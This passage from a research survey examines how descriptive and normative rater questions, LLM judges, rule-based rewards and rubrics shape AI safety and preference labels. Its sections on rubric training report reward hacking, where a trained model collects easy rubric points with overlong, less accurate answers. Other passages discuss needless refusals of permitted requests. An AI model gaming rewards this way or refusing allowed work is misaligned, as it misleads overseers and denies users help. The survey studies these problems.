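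### Neutral and safety-minded prompts

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, compared a neutral labeling prompt with one that also mentioned safety, fairness and avoiding harm. Three small open models labeled 500 tweets as hate speech or not. We might expect the safety language to make them flag more tweets, but all three flagged slightly fewer:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-minded prompt | Existing reference labels |
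|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 43.0% | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 75.2% | 70.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen | 70.6% | 68.6% | 43.0% |

These differences are small, and Qwen's amounts to only ten tweets. Both prompts also asked a feature question without giving a rule, so the comparison is closer to the 2023 condition in which descriptive raters were told what their answers were for than to the normative condition.

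People are sensitive to instructions too. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how crowdworkers and five language models responded to the same changes in instructions. The changes included different answer options, added definitions, typing errors and an instruction to respond fast. Changing the answer options or their format affected both people and models. Typing errors and reversed answer options affected people less than they affected models. None of the changes replaced a question about a feature with a question about a rule.

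### A test on the original items

Researchers could run the missing test fairly easily using the photographs and comments from the 2023 experiment. They could give a model either the three feature questions, each in a separate request and without the code, or the full code and a request for a verdict. To separate the possible causes of a gap, they could add the two conditions suggested earlier for people: a code with only one feature, and feature questions with the code visible but no request for a verdict.

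The same model could answer in every condition, because a model that starts each request afresh can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones. This would rule out differences between groups of raters as a cause of any gap.

Repeating each request would show how much random error contributes. When Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts again, their judges' verdicts differed in 0.7 to 6.8% of pairs. If each answer has a probability *e* of being a random slip, two runs will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A disagreement rate of 6.8% then implies that *e* is about 3.5%. For a dog with none of the three features, slips at that rate would produce a violation about 10% of the time on the descriptive route and 3.5% on the normative route, a gap of nearly 7 points. A gap of 15 or 20 points would need another explanation. (This calculation assumes the same error rate for every question,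 and it misses mistakes that a model repeats every time.)

Researchers should use several wordings of each question, avoid double negatives and keep the answer options the same throughout. They should also test several models, because repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people and are therefore a poor substitute for them. In the experiment by Nunes and colleagues, the standard deviation of ratings for the same story was 1.16 among people, but about 0.6 for both GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

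Real policies would need more feature questions than the pet code. One policy in *RuleSafe-VL* prohibits content that depicts or mocks sexual violence but allows content shared to condemn it or raise awareness of it. If no question covered that exception, the if-then logic would flag a campaign against sexual violence, and the missing question would be the cause of the gap.

### Are LLM judges harsher than people?

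Several studies comparing LLM judges with human labelers disagree about which are harsher. In *The Culture Within* (2026), Arif, Danisman and colleagues had two LLM judges assess whether advice from other models fit a documented cultural norm, such as not opening a gift immediately in Indonesia. Three people labeled some of the same responses with the same information. When a judge had labeled a response as fitting the norm, they agreed 96% of the time, but they agreed with only about 86% of the judges' labels overall, so the judges were stricter. The human check covered only 65 different responses.

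Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *UDHRBench*. Four LLM judges assessed whether responses from language models were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with expert labels. The table shows the results for a prompt that mentioned principles from the declaration, with percentages calculated from the published counts. In the table, a response counts as a violation if it undermined a right.

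| Judge | Violations according to experts | Violations according to judge | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.7% | 36.9% | 252 | 112 |
| Gemini | 32.7% | 32.6% | 195 | 198 |
| Grok | 32.7% | 30.5% | 153 | 229 |
| Fanar | 19.1% | 5.6% | 16 | 318 |

Raad and colleagues conclude that Gemini, Grok and Fanar miss violations more often than they raise false alarms. For Gemini, the difference was only three responses, and it reversed with a shorter prompt, which produced 224 false alarms and 189 missed violations. Fanar was far more lenient than the others, but its safety filter blocked it from judging many of the responses, especially those that violated rights, so its figures come from a different set.

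The judges also differed on 711 responses that the experts had labeled only partially consistent with human rights. The judges had to label each one either a violation or acceptable. ChatGPT called 62.3% of them violations, whereas Fanar called 90.8% acceptable.

Close agreement with people does not settle the question of severity. For *TenetBench* (2026), Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues had an LLM judge check answers against clauses from professional codes of ethics. The judge recorded whether an answer did what the user requested, whether it conflicted with the clause, and whether it contained a refusal or warning. A fixed formula then used these records to assign the final category. Whether an answer conflicts with a clause is a normative question, although the procedure resembles descriptive labeling.

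The judge agreed closely with specialists, scoring 0.89 to 0.93 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. When the researchers substituted a clause from another profession's code, 91% of the judge's violation verdicts changed to no violation, so the verdicts depended heavily on the clause. But an agreement score does not show whether the judge was stricter or more lenient than the specialists when they disagreed.

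Severity also varies between small models doing similar tasks. In the audit by Kotte, Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the inoffensive ones. Mistral wrongly flagged 60% of the tweets that were not hate speech. On hate speech, Zephyr flagged exactly the same share of tweets as the reference labels did, but only because the number of hateful tweets it missed equaled the number of harmless ones it flagged.

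Whether an LLM judge seems too harsh or too lenient also depends on which question the human raters answered. A judge that exactly reproduced the descriptive labels for school meals would seem too harsh when compared with the normative ones.

Nor does a judge's severity reveal its descriptive-normative gap. Suppose people find violations in 50% of items on the descriptive route and 35% on the normative route, while a model finds them in 60% on both. The model is harsher than people on either question, yet it has no gap at all. (These figures are invented.)

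## Which questions produce AI safety labels?

A safety label records whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is acceptable. Developers use these labels to teach assistants when to refuse and to train guardrails, which are separate models that block harmful requests and answers. Few of the questions that produce these labels are purely descriptive or purely normative. Many ask whether an answer is "safe", which could mean that it has some observable feature or that it follows a rule, depending on how the word is defined.

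### Fourteen kinds of harm

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used dataset from Peking University, contains about 334,000 safety labels for nearly 100,000 question-answer pairs. The questions came from collections meant to provoke harmful replies, and a small language model wrote the answers. Raters are instructed to consider the question when "determining whether the Answer (A) is safe". They check each pair against 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse and privacy violation, and the pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.

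This is the same if-then logic as in the pet code, but the categories mix descriptive and normative questions. Under drugs and weapons, the raters' guide mostly lists topics, including marijuana and laughing gas, without a rule on whether an answer may discuss them. The privacy category contains rules, such as that the model must refuse to give out someone's personal information even to their relatives. For political questions, raters judge whether the answer is neutral and covers both sides.

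At first, raters gave a single safety judgment and ranked competing answers in the same step. They often disagreed with the researchers, particularly about sensitive topics such as gun control. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after Ji and colleagues introduced the 14 categories and moved the ranking to a separate stage. Because they made both changes at once, the categories may not account for the whole increase. The increase also doesn't show whether the labels became harsher or more lenient.

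Small error rates can add up over 14 categories, as they can over three questions about a dog. With a 1% error rate per category, about 13% of harmless pairs would be labeled unsafe, though nobody has published the real rate.

In the ranking stage, every safe answer must rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. Under the guide, a flat refusal counts as safe, although a safe answer that offers advice is preferable. An informative answer labeled unsafe therefore ranks below a flat refusal. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of similar datasets, used a classifier to check the BeaverTails conversations labeled harmless and found that 19% of them had unhelpful answers. Ji and colleagues also collected a separate ranking for helpfulness, where the informative answer can rank higher, so the effect on a model depends on how its developer combines the two rankings.

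### Did the assistant break this rule?

DeepMind gave the raters of its chatbot Sparrow a more clearly normative task, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Raters saw a single rule, such as "Do not make assumptions about the user, only draw conclusions supported by the dialogue." They tried to get Sparrow to break the rule in conversation, then reported whether they had succeeded.

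When raters judge one rule at a time, their mistakes can't add up as they can over 14 categories. But unlike the people judging dogs and school meals, these raters had spent several minutes trying to make a chatbot break a rule, so they had a reason to see a violation. That could cancel out any reluctance to report one.

Language models now answer many such questions. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources and used them to write requests and answers in 13 language settings. Five language models received the relevant rules and decided whether each item broke them. The researchers kept only the items on which at least four models agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many contentious items, for which the 2023 experiment mostly found the largest differences between descriptive and normative questions.

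Labels can be inconsistent even when the labeler can read the policy. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell, from a policy and a summary of an AI agent's actions, if the agent broke the policy. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found 279 groups of identical items in it with conflicting labels. Some summaries may have left out details that distinguished the original cases, so the conflicts don't show which labels are wrong.

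### Small facts combined by a formula

OpenAI researchers tried a more descriptive method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). They were concerned that human raters without precise instructions would produce data that made a model overcautious or judgmental. Their method asks a language model many small questions about each answer and turns the results into a reward:

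1. The researchers write a policy that says what kind of response each type of request should get. The model should comply with some requests, refuse others briefly, and decline others with more care, such as requests about self-harm.
2. They break down the desired responses into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of an answer. Examples are that the answer contains an apology or that it judges the user.
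3. For each kind of response, they specify which combinations of propositions are ideal, less good or unacceptable.
4. A language model reads the request and the answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
5. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers choose the weights by fitting the formula to example answers, so that ideal answers score higher than unacceptable ones.
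6. They add this total to a score for helpfulness and train the assistant to produce answers with a high combined score.

The combined score is

R<sub>total</sub> = R<sub>helpful</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>n</sub>

where φ<sub>i</sub> is mainly the estimated probability of a proposition and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight.

The propositions are mostly descriptive questions, although "judgmental" is as loaded as "aggressive". The researchers make the normative decisions by choosing the desired response and ranking the combinations. The formula allows one feature to outweigh another, unlike the if-then logic of the pet code.

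A formula can also contain mistakes that nobody notices. One of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai checked was a set of programs for applying tax law. One program calculated the correct total for exemptions, $4,000, by counting a dependent twice and leaving out the taxpayer. Anyone who checked only the total would have missed both errors. Rules for AI answers are usually vaguer than tax law, so such errors would probably be harder to find.

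### Classifiers that read the policy

Older guardrails learn one definition of harm during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead reads a policy that the developer supplies with each request. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a policy based on the safety standards of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The prompt asks for a verdict based on "whether it violates or does not violate the policy below". This is a normative question, but the policy also defines features, such as what it means to "enable" or "endorse" a crime, and lists permitted content under each type of harm.

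The policy also tells the model to assume benign intent in ambiguous cases, except those involving the sexual exploitation of children. Balagopalan and colleagues suspected that their normative raters gave the benefit of the doubt without being told to. The policy's instruction is explicit, so a developer can remove it or limit it to certain harms.

In the researchers' main tests, gpt-oss-safeguard correctly passed 95% of the safe items but flagged only 74% of the unsafe ones, so it was lenient by this measure. But the reference labels came from several datasets with different definitions of harm, and when the researchers corrected some of those labels, they also used OpenAI's policies, which were not in the model's prompt. Some of the misses may therefore be violations of a policy the model was not given.

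CourtGuard, the researchers' own system, also takes policies as input. One language model argues that an answer is unsafe, another defends it, and a third scores the threat. The larger version of BabelGuard, a guardrail by Zhao and colleagues, answers both whether an item is safe in general and whether it breaks the rules the developer supplied. The two answers can differ, but that would not be a descriptive-normative gap, because judging whether an item is "safe in general" also applies a standard, though an unstated one.

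### A question about a poisonous plant

In one BeaverTails example, a user asks, "What can you tell me about foxglove?" The answer describes foxglove as a garden plant that people have used to treat heart conditions and warns that it contains digoxin, which can be toxic in large amounts. The answer's original label was "unsafe."

For a harder case, suppose someone asks how foxglove poisons people. The assistant explains that the plant's toxins disrupt the heartbeat and says to call emergency services if anyone has eaten it. It gives no dose and no advice on poisoning anyone. The label depends on the question:

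| Question about the answer | Kind of question | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Does it discuss a poison? | Descriptive | Unsafe, if any yes counts as a violation |
| Does it give instructions for poisoning someone? | Descriptive | Safe |
| The policy bars instructions for poisoning someone. Does the answer violate it? | Normative | Safe |

Suppose a developer uses these labels to train an assistant to choose between the explanation and a polite refusal. Under the topic question, the explanation is labeled unsafe and the refusal safe, so the assistant learns to refuse. After enough similar examples, it may also refuse a nursing student or a parent whose child has eaten a leaf. Under the policy question, both responses are labeled safe, so training can favor the more helpful one.

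The wording of a proposition can have the same effect in a reward formula. Say the explanation has a helpfulness score of 2 and the refusal 0.5, and the formula gives a weight of −3 to "gives instructions for poisoning someone". If the grading model puts the probability of this at 0.1 for the explanation and zero for the refusal, the explanation scores 1.7 and wins. If the proposition is "discusses a poison" and the probability is 0.95, the explanation scores −0.85 and loses. (These numbers are invented.)

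The topic question gives a different label from the policy because it covers far more than the policy prohibits. A developer can fix this badly chosen feature by writing a better question. The 2023 experiment found a gap between questions like those in the last two rows, whose labels should logically agree. The same gap would appear here if some raters said that an answer gave instructions for poisoning someone, while others, shown the same answer and the policy, said that it complied. A borderline answer, perhaps one that named the most toxic part of the plant, would be more likely to produce this gap.

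### The rules raters actually apply

Raters may not answer the question they were asked. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) introduces a way to infer each rater's personal rules from her labels, without asking her to explain them.

A language model first records which concepts are present in a conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the assistant. A second, much simpler model then looks for combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater will choose "unsafe", and outputs them as a short list of rules that anyone can read. To test the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference between the two copies.

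They then studied 350 conversations from a dataset called DICES, each rated by 123 people. The raters were supposed to judge whether the chatbot's response was safe, even if the user had said something harmful. The researchers compared each person's inferred rules with rules inferred from expert labels and found three common differences:

- Some raters judged the whole conversation, so they marked a harmless response unsafe because of what the user had said.
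- Some thought that changing the subject was not enough and that the chatbot should have refused or corrected the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Raters in the first group misunderstood the task. The instructions did not clearly settle the other two points, so raters in the other two groups had a reasonable case. In the published examples of all three patterns, the experts chose "safe" and these raters chose "unsafe".

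The method cannot detect a descriptive-normative gap, though. It uses the same list of concepts for every rater, so if knowing a rule made a rater less likely to see a response as a threat, the method would attribute the difference to her rules rather than to what she saw. It also assumes that a concept can only make a response less safe, so if a rater excused a mention of poison because it came with a warning, her inferred rules could not reflect that.

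### Old labels, checked against one policy

Suleymanov and colleagues also used CourtGuard to check the labels in existing datasets against MLCommons and OpenAI policies. When CourtGuard's label differed from the existing one, three people reviewed its reasoning, and the existing label was changed only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's label. This process changed 14.67% of the labels in a sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in a sample from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

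Some violations were originally labeled safe, including a convincing bomb threat in HarmBench, which tests whether people can trick models into harmful behavior. Other text was labeled unsafe even though it contained no violation. In BeaverTails, this included the foxglove answer, a comparison of pellet guns and BB guns, and a description of what forensic investigators look for on a dead body.

The direction of the label changes seems to depend on the dataset. ShieldGemma 9B, a guardrail that rarely flagged anything, agreed with 18% of the original BeaverTails labels in the sample and 33% of the corrected ones. That increase is about as large as the share of labels that changed, so nearly all the changes must have been from unsafe to safe. On HarmBench, its accuracy fell from 43% to 36%, which suggests that most changes there were from safe to unsafe.

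The drop in violations for BeaverTails is about as large as the descriptive-normative gap for school meals and dogs, but it has other explanations. Suleymanov and colleagues say the changes often reflect different policies, not mistakes. For example, BeaverTails treats one-sided political opinions as unsafe, while the MLCommons policy in their prompt has no such category.

The reviewers may also have been too willing to agree with CourtGuard, because they saw its reasoning before they decided. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that judge images by a stated policy, people who labeled the items without seeing the official answers matched them 88 to 90% of the time, while reviewers who saw the answers judged 95% of them reasonable. Seeing the answers could explain some of this difference, but part of it arises because people can find a label reasonable even when they would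 have chosen another.

At least one correction looks doubtful. A user asked how to find chop shops, where thieves take stolen cars apart, and the reviewers changed the label on the answer from safe to unsafe. But the advice in the published excerpt is mainly to contact the police and the motor vehicle department, and to ask junkyards and towing companies.

### Could the question cause needless refusals?

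A needless refusal occurs when an assistant declines a request that its own policy allows. No published study appears to have measured the descriptive-normative gap on AI outputs or tested whether it leads to needless refusals, so the link is still a hypothesis.

Training on descriptive labels could plausibly make an assistant refuse more often. If raters report prohibited features more readily than violations, descriptive labels will mark more borderline answers unsafe, and training on those labels will reward more refusals. The small models in the 2023 experiment did predict more violations after training on descriptive labels, but they only classified items and did not answer or refuse requests.

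The hypothesis also holds only if the gap persists through the rest of training. A developer may combine safety labels with helpfulness scores, as Ji and colleagues did, or add examples of sensitive questions that the assistant should answer. Either could cancel the effect of a few extra unsafe labels. If the gap is as small for AI answers as it was for forum comments, that effect may be small to begin with.

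OpenAI's experiment with rule-based rewards is the closest thing to a comparison, and its result is evidence against the hypothesis. Human evaluators found that the model trained with rule-based rewards, the more descriptive method, avoided needless refusals about 97% of the time, compared with about 85% for a model trained on human safety data. It also gave slightly more unsafe answers. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the two methods differed in much more than the question. The rule-based method used a language model instead of people to grade answers, and its formula could penalize unwanted refusals directly.

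Guardrails can also block harmless requests for reasons unrelated to how raters read a rule. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless phrases that often appear in attempts to trick AI systems. The guardrails it tested were often too sensitive to the wording. Its full collection of nearly 184,000 items came from 37 sources. The researchers converted most existing labels to a shared set of categories and had language models relabel others according to a written policy. In a collection like this, two items can both be labeled "unsafe" because of answers to different questions, and a developer who later finds that a model refuses too much can't tell from the labels which question was responsible.

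## Should an AI answer be judged item by item or as a whole?

Besides safety labels, developers of AI assistants need data on which of two acceptable answers is better, and they face a similar choice in how to collect it. They can use a rubric, a list of separate criteria whose scores add up to a total, or ask for a holistic judgment, such as a single comparison of two answers. In a large test on legal work, the two methods ranked answers differently, which would not happen if quality were the sum of its parts. However, this result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it first appears.

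### How a judgment becomes a training signal

A comparison records only which answer won. To turn many comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden quality θ. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(θ<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(θ<sub>A</sub>) + exp(θ<sub>B</sub>))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a reward model to predict these scores for new answers, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, without anyone having to say what makes an answer good.

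With a rubric, someone has to write the criteria in advance. A well-known example is HealthBench, a 2025 test of how models handle medical conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and its developers worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each conversation has its own physician-written criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points, and an LLM judge decides separately whether an answer meets each one. Faults carry negative points, so a bad answer can score below zero.

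Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training as well as testing. If *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight of a criterion, and *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the reward is

R = (*w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>) / (*w*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>k</sub>)

The model writes 16 answers to the same question, an LLM judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. OpenAI's weighted safety propositions work in much the same way.

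### Lawyers tried both methods

*JudgmentBench* (2026), from researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts had written the tasks and their rubrics, which came from Harvey's private collection.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to every task at three levels of quality, prompting it for work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness. They treated the intended order as the correct ranking of the answers.

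The raters were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs. The method alternated from task to task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences. The researchers describe the two sets as coming from the same experts on the same items. Both methods did use the same pool of lawyers and the same tasks, but no lawyer judged a task both ways, and each answer had 50 versions, so two lawyers rarely saw the same one.

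To compare the methods, the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task, ranked the three levels, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the intended order. For *n* items without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. With three levels, it can take only four values:

| Order that the judgments produce | Σ*d*² | ρ |
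|---|---|---|
| The intended order | 0 | 1 |
| Two neighboring levels swapped | 2 | 0.5 |
| Best level last, or worst level first, with the other two in order | 6 | −0.5 |
| The intended order reversed | 8 | −1 |

The lawyers' preferences averaged 0.908 and their rubric scores only 0.150, on a scale where random orders would average zero. The lawyers were also faster at giving preferences, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric score.

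Individual lawyers chose the intended answer in 66.9% of comparisons, despite the correlation of 0.908. When they used rubrics, the intended answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half.

Pooling the lawyers' choices made this modest difference much larger. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of choosing the intended answer, a majority would choose it about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each had a 54.2% chance. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair should expect the smaller difference of 12.7 percentage points, rather than about 29.

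### The two methods differed in more than one way

The lawyers with rubrics judged separate criteria, and they judged one answer at a time. The other lawyers judged overall quality, and they had two answers side by side. Either difference could explain the result, because the experiment with lawyers filled only two of the four possible cells:

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
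|---|---|---|
| **Separate criteria** | Rubric score (tested) | Which answer does better on each criterion? |
| **Overall quality** | How good is this answer, from 1 to 10? | Which answer is better? (tested) |

People may find it easier to say which of two memos is better than to score each one. If so, comparing the memos criterion by criterion would have worked well too, and the separate criteria would not be the problem.

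The lawyers with rubrics also had to follow criteria that other experts had chosen, while those making comparisons could use their own idea of good work. A poor rubric would produce a poor ranking even if scoring by criteria were a sound method.

Other studies address some of the gaps, but they use language models as judges. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a test on 205 student answers from four American law-school exams. GPT-5's grades were closer to the professors' when it had their rubrics. Scoring each criterion separately didn't bring the grades any closer, and neither did comparing answers in pairs with the rubric in view. In this test the rubric mattered more than the format, but using the professors' own grades as the reference probably favored their rubrics.

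Gunjal and colleagues had an LLM judge rate one answer at a time and varied how it did so. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained on 1-to-10 ratings made without a rubric scored 23.9%. When the judge was given a rubric but still gave one overall rating, the trained model scored 35.9%. In their main experiments, overall ratings made with a rubric also worked better than adding up the criteria with fixed weights. HealthBench grades by rubric, so the test favored models trained with rubrics, much as the normative test set favored normative models in 2023. That can't explain why the overall rating beat the fixed sum, since both methods used rubrics.

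### The researchers built the correct order

Nobody had an independent measure of how good the legal answers were. The intended order came from words in a prompt, and someone who always picked the longer answer would have agreed with that order in 99.3% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. Claude had rewritten the weaker answer in each pair to be longer, while the excellent answer stayed the same. The excellent answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Under a simple model in which length helps one answer as much as it hurts the other, about 66% of the excellent answer's original advantage over chance was associated with length. This does not necessarily show bias, because a longer memo may cover exceptions a client needs to know about, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker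 answers in other ways.

The small differences in rubric scores may also have been accurate. When answers from different levels were compared on individual criteria, they received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The criteria may have been too coarse to detect better analysis, or the answers at all three levels may have contained much the same required points, which is plausible because one model wrote them all from the same documents.

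When GPT-5.4 scored the answers with the rubrics, those of higher intended quality earned more points on average for their merits (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3) but also lost more for faults such as hallucinations and irrelevant material (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The "excellent" answers therefore had the lowest average total, at 7.3, compared with 7.5 and 7.6 for the two lower levels. If the deductions were deserved, the intended order was partly wrong. However, removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own rubric rankings, so the deductions can't be the main reason those rankings did badly.

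The intended levels also rose or fell in all six respects together, which could favor judging by overall impression. Real memos are often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. The researchers tested such mixtures with GPT-5.4, and comparisons kept a similar advantage. They have not repeated the test with lawyers.

### What an overall preference can miss

A lawyer who disagrees with a rubric score can find the criterion responsible and argue about it, which isn't possible with a bare preference for one answer over another. As Nagl points out, a preference also doesn't give an answer a grade that still holds when the other answers change.

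*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared overall preference scores with the kinds of errors in language models' answers. The scores reflected many types of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency. People preferred more assertive answers, and assertiveness also skewed their judgments of errors. The paper found preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive, which would make factual mistakes harder to notice.

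Whoever writes a rubric has to decide how much accuracy counts, but good criteria do not guarantee a sound total score. Nagl describes a Polish study of a professional law exam in which an LLM judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The LLM judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

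### A better total for a worse answer

One rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published shows how this can happen. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too quickly is risky.

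In an invented example, Answer A works through the formula correctly, interprets the patient's blood values, and explains why the first dose should be only part of the total, but then recommends 500 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains only that a faster correction would be dangerous.

| Criterion | Points available | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
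| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **22** | **17** | **9** |

A doctor about to treat the patient should prefer B, because A recommends more than three times the reference dose. The rubric still gives A almost twice as many points.

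Raising the weight of the dose above 13 would put B ahead, but no set of fixed weights can handle every case. Showing the calculation improves an answer with the right dose, because the doctor can check it. If the dose is wrong, a convincing calculation could make the answer worse, because the doctor is more likely to trust a dose when the working is shown. The weight for showing the calculation would therefore have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second. A weighted sum can't represent this interaction between the two criteria unless its author adds a condition, such as awarding points for the calculation only if the dose is right.

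A holistic rater can consider the interaction without being told to. But she could also miss the wrong dose and choose A because it is longer and sounds more authoritative.

### Training on the total

The problem gets worse when a model trains on rubric totals, because it can learn to collect the easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics combined by a weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's usual criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

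The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how they combined the scores. Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost nothing. This is good evidence that adding up the points was part of the cause, but it was not the whole cause, since even the researchers' full method, which also includes a fault for each group that cancels its credit, reached only 36.8.

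Adding up criteria fails in some domains but not in others. When LLM judges compared answers without seeing a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in creative writing and dialogue.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) saw the same reversal in medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but explained it differently. Strong LLM judges preferred the trained model's answers when judging with the rubric and the original model's answers when judging without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of certain content and left out important failures. This weakens the argument that rubrics protect accuracy, because a rubric penalizes only the errors its author thought of.

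Weaker judge models add mistakes of their own. When GPT-4o-mini graded the medical training answers, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly credited early in training, and 65% later on. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was to credit a criterion that had two requirements when the answer met only one.

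Some developers combine the two methods. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of legal preference data, used a model or a fixed rule to score answers, then paired answers whose scores clearly differed. A person checked each pair against the rubric, and the pair was kept only if the person agreed with the scores. This should remove many mistakes. But if the person noticed the wrong dose, it would also discard pairs like the two bicarbonate answers, which are the pairs that could teach a model that the total is misleading.

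### How this differs from facts and rules

The bicarbonate answers and the scruffy terrier both raise the question of whether an overall judgment follows from judgments of the parts. For the terrier it must, because the pet code defines a violation by three features. But no rule defines a good medical answer as the sum of seven scores, so a doctor who prefers the answer with the lower total is not being inconsistent, and the weights on the scores may be wrong.

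A lawyer who picks one memo over another is not applying a rule, so the lawyer has no violation to excuse and no one to give the benefit of the doubt. The JudgmentBench results are therefore not evidence for or against a gap between descriptive and normative labels.

The parts also combine differently, since a strength in one place can make up for a failing in another in a weighted sum but not in the pet code. A rubric becomes more like the pet code if its criteria are grouped so that an answer must meet all of them to earn the group's points. Grouping also brings back the pet code's sensitivity to error, because if a judge marks the criteria one at a time, a single mistaken "no" loses a good answer all of the group's points.

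## Which question should raters be asked, and how can its effect be checked?

A developer who needs to know whether something breaks a rule can ask raters a descriptive or a normative question. If the two questions produce different labels, the developer has to decide which to use as the standard, because that determines what counts as a mistake when training and testing a model.

### The case for the normative label

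Balagopalan and colleagues argue that an automated decision system is meant to reach the verdicts people would reach, so the correct label is "arguably" the one people give when asked directly whether an item violates the rule. For example, a tenant has a fair complaint if software flags their dog from a photograph, but most people who read the pet code and looked at the same photograph would have let the dog stay.

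It matters who the raters are, though. The building's managers may have banned large dogs because the elevators are small. If raters approve a gentle Great Dane because it looks harmless, they are making a human judgment that the managers would not accept. Balagopalan and colleagues expect normative judgments to vary between groups, cultures, places and times, and they want public oversight of automated systems to consider who does the judging. This variation weakens their argument a little, since there may be no single human judgment for a model to reproduce.

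Raters asked for a verdict can also confuse whether someone broke a rule with whether she deserves blame. Many of Turri and Blouw's participants denied that Doreen, the driver with the faulty speedometer, broke the speed limit, although they knew how fast she was going. A police force might want to let her off but would still want a record that she was driving at 60 in a 55 zone, and a descriptive label keeps that fact separate from the decision to forgive her.

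### The case for the descriptive label

Descriptive labels promise consistency, easier audits and some protection against bias.

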